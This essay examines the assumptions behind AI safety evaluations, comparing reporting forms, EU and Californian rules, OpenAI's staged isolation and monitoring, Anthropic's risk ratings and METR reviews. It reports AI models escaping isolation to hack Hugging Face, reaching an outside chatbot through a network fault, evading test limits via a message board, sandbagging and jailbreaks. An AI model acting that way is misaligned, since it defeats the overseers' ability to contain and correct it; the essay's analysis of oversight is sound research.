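The expiry date covers changes that nobody notices. A fixed model's weights don't improve, but people find better prompts and write better tools for it without announcing each improvement. No one has measured how fast this happens, so Heron's six months is a judgement. For a claim about a developer's future models, the doubling time of the frontier time horizon gives some guidance. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon roughly triples in six months, so a six-month claim needs at least a threefold margin before any allowance for measurement error.

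If Heron's company adds a web browser to the model in April, the range statement lapses that day, five months before its expiry date. The evaluators would rerun the tests on the 12 servers with the browser. They would also have to ask whether browsing opens a route that those tests didn't cover, such as looking up an employee's details for a trick email.

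## What evaluation reports already disclose

Heron's evaluators had to derive their list of assumptions themselves, but they could report it using existing forms. Researchers and governments have designed several for AI evaluations, and each has room for part of such a list.

### Twenty reports scored against a form

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form covering six kinds of context: who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout the form, evaluators should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge limitations. The assumptions include how the test relates to real outcomes, which threat models the evaluators considered, and what they counted as good performance.

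The entry on what was tested includes "obsolescence criteria", the changes after which the findings no longer apply. Staufer and colleagues' examples are substantial further training, a new system component and a new setting. Heron's range statement has a similar clause.

The researchers based the form on 25 earlier papers, and by their scoring 23 of these made the reporting of assumptions a central argument. They then scored 20 reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. Counting up their scores gives this table:

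| Item | No information | Minimal | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifications | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Assumptions | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Limitations | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Who the evaluators are | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| What they tested | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| How they tested it | 0 | 17 | 3 |
| Access and resources | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Who chose and paid them | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Review | 2 | 14 | 4 |

Eight reports covered their limitations comprehensively, but none did so for their assumptions. One likely reason is that limitations are easier to write, because they needn't name anything a reader could check. Staufer and colleagues found that even the justifications and limitations usually didn't refer to specific choices of method.

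The scores measure how thoroughly a report covers an item, not how good the evaluation was. A report could get full marks for review by stating that there was no outside review and explaining why. Most of the reports date from 2024, so the counts may not describe today's practice. Practice also varied within companies. Google DeepMind's four documents averaged between 0.56 and 1.44 out of 2.

### Cards that software fills in

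Because people tend not to fill in new forms, Reuel and colleagues designed their Evaluation Cards so that software can complete much of each card from existing public records. (Jo and Wilson's card of almost the same name is unrelated.) The framework behind the cards covers an evaluation from design to publication. Its headings include validity, contamination and awareness, but assumptions have no heading of their own. Evaluators don't have to complete every field.

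The researchers left out decisions that rarely appear in publications, because asking for them would discourage people from using the cards. That is reasonable, but it means the software can't recover an assumption that nobody wrote down.

The cards are better at showing what a score covers. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH is its accuracy on the advanced questions in a subset called MATH-500, as recorded by Artificial Analysis. Someone who saw only "0.994 on MATH" would probably assume it covered a wider range of questions.

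Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Developers may have described some of these settings in documents that the software didn't read.

For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The organisations may have used different set-ups, so these disagreements don't show who was wrong. But they are a reason to list "another competent evaluator would get about the same score" as an assumption whenever a safety claim relies on a single party's figure.

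### The Canadian guidance

The AAIMES Network's guidance on what evaluators should share is the Canadian contribution to a series by government institutes. It does not list assumptions among the five items it sets as a minimum, which are the purpose of the evaluation and the context of use, the method, the exact model and settings, the caveats and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest.

However, the guidance is more specific about range than either card is. Under it, evaluators should make clear whether a result concerns a single attempt or a user who asks the same thing in hundreds of ways, and say where results may not generalise. If Heron's evaluators had started from this guidance, they would have had to address how many attempts a user can make, whereas they could have completed an audit card without mentioning it.

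The guidance also comes closest to covering the direction of error. It warns that an AI grader can systematically misclassify refusals and so skew a result one way or the other, and it recommends that people check a sample. Heron's list covers the direction of error for every assumption, not only for grading.

| Column of the assumption list | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards | Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
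| Assumption | Explicitly required | No heading of its own | Not among the five items |
| Evidence | Reasons for each choice | Validity, scoring and contamination | Reasons for the metrics and methods |
| Range | Scope, and changes that make the result obsolete | Context, and the exact part of the benchmark | Context of use, and where the result may not generalise |
| Direction of error | No separate entry | No heading of its own | Systematic errors in grading |
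| Sign of failure | Partly, through the obsolescence criteria | Partly, through differences between organisations' scores | No separate entry |

Audit Cards are therefore the best starting point for writing an assumption list, and the Canadian guidance is the best check on the list's range column. The automated part of an Evaluation Card mostly covers methods, including settings such as the prompt template and the randomness of the output. Readers need these settings to repeat the test, but they don't establish what the score means.

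### What the law requires

None of these forms is compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their general-purpose models that could pose large-scale risks, which the Act calls systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for such models is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before release. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain the company's assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. These are the official requirements closest to a list of assumptions with ranges.

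The code explicitly requires companies to state their assumptions about how people will use the model, but this requirement covers much less of the reasoning from a test score to a claim about risk. For example, companies must do elicitation well and take precautions against sandbagging, but they can do both without writing down what their conclusion would be worth if the precautions failed. The full report also goes to the AI Office, so outsiders may see only a summary.

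California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part when they release a new frontier model. The summaries have no separate item for assumptions.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices meet both the Californian law and the European code. It covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and to some that only its staff use, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

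U.S. federal guidance on reporting is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a guide to automated evaluations, NIST 800-2, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation offers a template for evaluation reports. The AAIMES Network describes its advice as consistent with NIST 800-2 and recommends templates like the center's, as long as they stay flexible. It warns that rigid templates could encourage developers to game them.

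Companies also set rules for themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, covers what the company's risk reports must contain, what it may redact and how outsiders review them.

### OpenAI's safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition from safety-critical industries that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application, so the application determines the conditions under which the case must hold.

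OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, defines safety cases more loosely, as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI believes "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing" any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

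Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles a model in three stages: research, use by staff, and release. A news summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it enters the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

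The stages work as ranges, because OpenAI relies on different protections in each. During research, it doesn't trust a model's good behaviour to prevent harm, so it relies on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it. When staff start to use the model in their work, it gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages and source code, so OpenAI can no longer rely on isolation. It has to rely more on filters, monitoring and the model's own behaviour, which it tests before allowing the change.

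OpenAI discloses nearly everything an assumption list would contain about the isolation itself. The assumption is that research models can't reach the internet, and it applies during the research stage. The evidence comes from teams of OpenAI's strongest models, which keep trying to break out. The sign of failure is a monitor detecting that a model has reached the internet. The monitor then alerts the security staff and stops the job automatically.

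The column for the direction of error is missing. For example, a model in training may become more capable than the models that tested its isolation and could then find a way out that they missed, which would be an error in the unsafe direction.

Two incidents give OpenAI reason to watch for signs of failure. In July, one of its research models escaped its isolation during a hacking evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, an agent in training used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

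OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But the time a model has for doing damage is

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

and the 35 seconds cover only the last part. In September, the second part was by far the longest. The automatic stop should shorten it for the failures that the monitor recognises. For anything else, the list would need an estimate of how long people take to decide.

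### Auditing one alignment rating

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model and risk reports that cover several months. One of the company's ratings shows how much these documents disclose about a single conclusion and what happened when a premise changed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, compares the model with an earlier one, Claude Fable 5. According to its executive summary, Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, Anthropic had assessed Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, and Opus 5 shows "no new concerning alignment properties". The summary also considers Opus 5's covert capabilities, roughly its ability to do things unnoticed. The argument has the form

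risk(Opus 5) ≤ risk(Fable 5), and risk(Fable 5) is very low

so the risk from Opus 5 is very low too.

Three weeks later, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which reviews the report from a security point of view, notes that the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, explains that the rating rose because Anthropic had become less certain after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

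The table lists the assumptions the July conclusion depends on. "Not stated" means the assumption does not appear in the summary's comparison with Fable 5, where a reader in a hurry would look for it.

| Assumption | Stated? | Evidence | Range | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 is no more capable than Fable 5 | Yes | Evaluations before release | "Overall", so it could be more capable in some areas | Opus 5 card, executive summary |
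| Fable 5's alignment risk is very low | Yes | Anthropic's earlier assessment | In doubt since August, when the general rating rose to "low" | Opus 5 card, executive summary; Fable 5.1 card, p. 2 |
| Opus 5 has no new concerning alignment properties | Yes | Evaluations before release | Properties that those evaluations could detect | Opus 5 card, executive summary |
| A model that meets the first and third conditions is no riskier than Fable 5 | Not stated | None given there | Similar users, tools and access | Implied by the comparison |
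| Models behave in use as they do in tests | Not stated | The later incidents count against it | None given there | Implied; incidents on p. 2 of the Fable 5.1 card |
| The rating remains current | Not stated | None given there | It held for three weeks | Implied |

Anthropic stated three of the six assumptions in a few lines and named the comparison model, so a reader could trace what depended on Fable 5's rating. When the incidents cast doubt on that rating, the company raised the rating and published the reason, whereas engineers at Hartford had explained away a similar discrepancy.

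The change doesn't affect the comparison. If Fable 5's risk is low rather than very low, it follows only that Opus 5's risk is at most low, and it may well be lower. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Opus 5 attacked far less often than Mythos 5. This supports the third assumption, at least for hacking exercises, unless Opus 5 behaved well because it recognised the test.

However, someone who read only the July card would still believe that the risk was very low. Adding a line such as "This rating lapses if we revise Fable 5's" would have prevented that and taken Anthropic almost no work. Both the EU's code and the obsolescence criteria in *Audit Cards* call for this kind of condition.

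The fourth assumption deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests, because risk depends on more than capability and character. If a company gives a model to more people, or lets it work for longer without supervision, the model may do more harm than a more capable one that few people use. To defend the inequality, Anthropic would also have to compare how people use the two models.

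The comparison also works only for a model that is no more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic reports on the same page of the September card that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it has released, so it couldn't have argued that their cyber capabilities were safe because an equally capable earlier model had been safe.

The developer still sometimes reports risk as a change from an earlier assessment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November system card, describes section 2.4 as an "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta". This saves readers from rereading the full argument with every release. But a series of updates is only as reliable as the assessment it starts from, so each card should name that assessment and list the assumptions it carries over.

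Most of the underlying argument belongs in the August risk report. Its three threat models are misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the misalignment model, in section 2 of the report, as more formal than the other two. A formal model makes assumptions easier to find because each step needs a premise before the next can follow.

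*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also disclosed problems with the evidence behind other ratings. The company's best tests of automated research had become saturated. Anthropic kept its rating of "low" for this risk but with noticeably less confidence, which is the right response when a test can no longer measure improvement.

The other problem was a gap in a classifier, software that screens for dangerous requests or answers. The gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it, and the company revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. An assumption list would have needed to include the assumption that the classifier was working, along with a sign that it wasn't. Testing the classifier each week with a request it should catch might have revealed the gap much sooner.

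## Whether publishing the list should be required

No law yet requires developers to list all the assumptions behind an evaluation. In a paper written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Thiergart say they want such a law. They also want it to stop development when the assumptions lack support, which is a much larger demand.

### The argument for a halting rule

Their case has five steps:

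1. Regulation of dangerous AI may rely heavily on evaluations.
2. An evaluation shows how a system did on certain tests, and any wider conclusion depends on assumptions.
3. A developer that can't justify those assumptions can't use the evaluation to argue that its system is safe.
4. Developers should therefore publish their assumptions with a justification for each, and outside experts should assess them.
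5. If a developer provides no list, or the experts find its justifications inadequate, development should stop.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fifth also depends on the premise that the developer must show safety before it continues, rather than a regulator having to show danger before it intervenes. Most countries put the burden of proof on the developer for new medicines and on the regulator for most software.

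An evaluation that reveals danger would also trigger a halt. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to keep running evaluations even when they can't justify the assumptions, because the results are still informative. They object only to using such results as proof of safety.

For high-risk systems they want the assumptions to hold "with very high probability", and this is stricter than it may sound. If ten assumptions each have a 95% chance of holding, and they are independent, all ten hold with a probability of only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Write pᵢ for the chance that assumption i fails. Then, whether or not the assumptions are independent,

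P(at least one fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀

To be sure of keeping this below 5%, the developer needs about 99.5% confidence in each assumption, but for most entries on Heron's list, nobody could tell 95% confidence from 99.5%. If an assumption fails, the argument no longer rules out harm, though harm won't necessarily follow.

### Publish, be reviewed, be bound

A law could require only that the list be published, require outside review as well, or make that review binding. Heron's evaluators had no evidence on whether the model could help a novice break in with a phishing email, and the consequences of that gap would depend on which of these the law required.

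| Requirement | What the company must do | What happens about the trick emails |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Release the list with its evidence | Readers see "None yet", and the company may release Heron |
| Publish and be reviewed | Also let outside experts assess the list and publish their verdict | The experts call the gap serious, and the company may still release Heron |
| Publish and be bound | Also stop if the experts find the evidence inadequate | The company has to test the emails or add safeguards first |

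Publishing the list helps when outsiders have something to compare it with. The citizen who complained about Hartford's sagging roof got only reassurance. Had the city published the predicted deflection, anyone able to measure the roof could have shown that the prediction was wrong.

Non-binding review already happens. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February argument about the risks of automated research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

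Under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, that verdict would have been grounds for a halt. Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models had been low, though it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So a halt in May might have stopped work that the same reviewer later judged to carry little catastrophic risk. That doesn't show the rule is wrong, since the argument available in May didn't support its conclusion and nobody could have known from it that the risk was low. But a binding rule will sometimes stop safe work, because work can be safe even when the evidence for its safety is inadequate.

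Voluntary review is weak in a different way, because the company can refuse it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing. A company may also control what the reviewer publishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even an unused veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers don't know how many a company has blocked.

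### Could the list become a formality?

A company required to publish a list of its assumptions will comply, but its lawyers will prefer entries that nobody can prove wrong. In the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, even the justifications seldom referred to specific choices of method. A legal duty could easily produce lists that are just as unspecific.

The best defence against empty entries is to insist on the range and the sign of failure, the columns that are hardest to fill with stock phrases. "Elicitation was adequate" is not enough if the entry must also state what would show that it wasn't. Reviewers could pick a few entries at random and try to produce the sign of failure. A regulator could also keep old lists and record what happened to each entry. If, across hundreds of lists, no failed entry has delayed a release or changed a risk rating, the lists have become a formality.

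### Can it ever be complete?

Barnett and Thiergart call their own list "non-exhaustive", yet they want developers to supply a comprehensive one. No developer can be certain that its list is complete. A missing entry matters little if the law requires only publication, because an outsider may notice it and add it. It matters more under a binding rule, because the experts can halt development only over assumptions they know about, and a developer that justifies everything on the list may still proceed on an assumption nobody thought of.

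Regulators could at least estimate how much is missing, in the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They ask two reviewers to list the assumptions separately. If one finds n₁, the other n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ n₂ / m

If one reviewer lists 12 assumptions and the other lists 10, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 15. Together they have found 14, so about one is missing. The calculation itself errs on the unsafe side, because it assumes that every assumption is equally easy to find and that the reviewers think independently, whereas people from the same field tend to overlook the same things. The true number is therefore probably higher, and a large estimated gap is more informative than a small one.

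### Secrets

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for entries that would alert malicious actors to a new way of causing harm. They don't discuss trade secrets, which were the main obstacle in the most important recent case.

Anthropic gave the evaluator METR unusual access to its research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), this access included training metrics, computing budgets, test scores of unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with staff. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3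 times. It attributed most of the speed-up, with substantial uncertainty, to the use of AI in the research.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers got these conclusions without it. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't interpret that evidence for themselves.

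Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, accepting that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and calling this a trade-off that the company continues to assess (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day that a reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would hold it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, same title).

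A published list could make a similar distinction between an assumption and the evidence for it, because the assumption is usually much less sensitive. Stating that "no shortage of computing power will slow the research down" reveals nothing sensitive, but publishing the internal figures behind it might. The public row could state the assumption, mark the evidence as withheld, and name whoever has seen it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends a similar arrangement. The company can't publish everything, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share their reasoned conclusions.

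Somebody also needs to compare the public version with the private one. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Stating publicly that the figure might exceed two would have revealed no more about Anthropic's methods, and a range column would have required it. This kind of check is possible when reviewers receive both the redacted and unredacted drafts, as they did for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

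How much a company needs to hide depends on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Research speed is harder to discuss openly because the evidence for it would also show others how to work faster.

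### Where the comparison with structures breaks down

Engineers can use a fuller theory to calculate the error in a simple beam formula, but evaluators have no such theory to calculate how far 12 practice servers fall short of real ones. Their range column records where somebody has tested, and they can only guess what happens between tested points.

An attacker with a language model may also keep testing for weak points until one fails, whereas the wind load on a bridge isn't aimed at its weak points. A table of steel properties stays useful for decades, but one of METR's assumptions went from harmless to decisive in seven months.

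The comparison can also flatter engineers. The designers at Hartford and Sleipner had all the theory they needed, and it saved neither structure.

Shimi's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022) lists six assumptions that science and engineering normally rely on. Shimi argues that all six fail for strongly optimizing systems, which steer the world towards some result so effectively that people can't interrupt them. The table's last column gives Shimi's argument, and the column for present systems applies the list to the evidence on today's models.

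| Assumption | Meaning | Present systems | Strongly optimizing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | The quantities involved have limits that people can estimate | Holds in tests, where evaluators cap tools and computation; users may exceed the caps | No useful limit known on what the system could do |
| Direct access | Researchers can experiment on the thing itself | Holds for the system, but not for the harm | Fails until such a system exists |
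| Iteration | People can fail safely and try again | Has mostly held so far | Fails if the first failure is catastrophic |
| Relaxed ergodicity | Averaging over what a system might do now predicts what it will do later | Fails when users search for a rare success | Fails, because the system makes improbable outcomes probable |
| Closedness | A simplified setting contains everything that matters | Has already failed | Fails, because the system exploits whatever the model left out |
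| Straightforward reaction | An intervention has a predictable effect | Often fails | Fails, because the system reaches the same result another way |

Closedness is the clearest problem for evaluators today. The House of Commons committee letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) recounts how the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July got round the limits of their test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. Shimi compares such failures to side-channel attacks in computer security, which exploit something that the formal model of a system omits, such as a chip's power consumption. Interventions have also had unexpected effects. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person didn't stop its attacks, although an explicit ban mostly did.

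The concerns about iteration and direct access apply mainly to future systems. OpenAI could pause after its incidents, fix the faults and continue. Apollo engineers did the same, testing engines and seams until they stopped breaking. Shimi doubts that anyone could do this with a system whose first serious failure might leave no chance to fix it. Evaluators also have far more to experiment on now than they did in 2022, including models that can break into real companies' computer systems.

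Shimi points out that these failures make one another worse. Without a bound on what a system can do, nobody can tell how bad a failed first attempt would be, so iteration isn't safe. Researchers then can't wait for direct access before solving the problem. Entries in an assumption list can also fail together, though on a smaller scale. If Heron deliberately underperformed, that would undermine both the elicitation entry and the trial with novices, so the list should note which entries are linked in this way.

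Shimi's argument is conceptual and gives no way to measure when a system is strong enough for it to apply. Shimi asks readers to debate the six assumptions, not to accept that they all fail. A current evaluation would therefore list closedness and predictable reactions as assumptions that need evidence.

### Does weak theory make the list more necessary?

Supporters of a compulsory list can argue that it is needed because AI evaluation lacks an established theory. When an engineer writes "Euler–Bernoulli beam", colleagues know the four assumptions without a list. AI evaluations have no such shorthand, so readers can't reconstruct the assumptions an evaluator leaves out.

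This is a good argument for publication, and it also supports review. METR didn't need a theory of AI to see that a survey was too small and badly framed. But a reviewer who can recognise a bad justification may still be unable to certify a good one, because there is no known way to convert two weeks of work on prompts into a margin of error. Experts applying a halting rule would therefore be more reliable when they found a list inadequate than when they approved it.

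A list could also increase false confidence, because readers may take ten completed rows as proof that the evaluation is sound. Barnett and Thiergart hope that a rigorous list will have the opposite effect. A regulator could test this by giving officials the same flawed evaluation with and without a list, and comparing how many would approve the release.

### What a halting rule would stop

Barnett and Thiergart list several assumptions that they say developers can't currently justify. Nobody can rigorously show that a precursor ability must come before a dangerous one, or predict whether there will be a gap between the two and how large it will be. Forecasters lack the track record that would justify trusting them. Of the seven assumptions about future models, Barnett and Thiergart think only the tracking of inputs is clearly feasible, and even that depends on developers reporting honestly.

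Applied literally, the rule would stop any developer that relied on tests of today's model to show that training a stronger one is safe. Critics could fairly call this a ban on frontier development. Barnett and Thiergart could reply that if nobody can show the next step is safe, the rule isn't at fault. Both sides describe the same effect but disagree about who should bear the consequences of not knowing whether the next step is safe.

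A milder rule would let a company do only what its justified assumptions cover. When engineers can't show that an old bridge will carry 40 tonnes, the authorities may post a limit of 10 tonnes instead of closing it. Heron's company could likewise release the model with one attempt per user, or keep it on an isolated network. This works for uses of an existing model but less well for training, because a new model may be dangerous if it escapes or someone steals it before anyone has tested it. To set a safe limit on the next training run, a regulator would need to know the gap between the warning sign and the danger, which nobody can predict.

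Any halting rule also needs a judge whom people trust. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to both. Masnick, a technology writer who opposed the decision, reports that the government acted because of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had alerted it. A day later, Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026) blamed an old political grudge instead. Whatever the true reason, a list agreed in advance would have let outsiders check whether a jailbreak of that kind was grounds for taking the models offline.

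Proposals for a formal power to halt AI development are under discussion. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records that a British MP asked whether ministers had talked to their American counterparts about letting the US government do this temporarily on safety grounds. The answer, on 3 December, described general cooperation on AI and didn't mention the proposal.

### Who decides what is adequate

Somebody has to decide whether a 22% chance of a break-in is acceptable, and no test can settle that. Heron's company chose the claim, the test and the pass mark itself, whereas the developer of an office block has to meet safety factors set by public codes.

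Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that AI companies gain authority by describing evaluations in the language of standards. A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, which experts develop and a recognised body usually approves. In other fields, people first agree on the standard, then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. In AI, companies and researchers release evaluations first, often with little deliberation, and policymakers treat them as though they were based on an agreed standard. Decisions about privacy or child safety then pass from regulators and specialists in those subjects to AI experts, many of whom work for the companies.

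One of their examples is Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compared AI with aeroplanes and cars. He argued that the science of testing AI was much less developed and that the government should fund research on measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation and putting technical experts at its centre. Amodei was right about the state of the science, and their essay analyses rhetoric without measuring how much it influences officials. But the warning applies equally to comparing AI with beams. An assumption list laid out like an engineer's table can seem more credible than it should, because engineers have long experience with steel and nobody has comparable experience with AI.

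Abdu and Jacobs don't think making evaluations more like standards would solve this, because it could add to their unwarranted authority. Standards have also served private interests, as when powerful firms promoted complex ones to raise costs for competitors. A long compulsory list of assumptions could likewise raise costs for small developers. Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to agree on the goals first, with experts in the relevant harms and the people affected taking part, and to evaluate systems afterwards.

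Barnett and Thiergart leave open who would choose the outside experts and what those experts would count as adequate. If Heron's evaluators followed Abdu and Jacobs's order of work, security specialists and owners of small companies would help set the acceptable chance of a break-in before the first of the 60 attempts.
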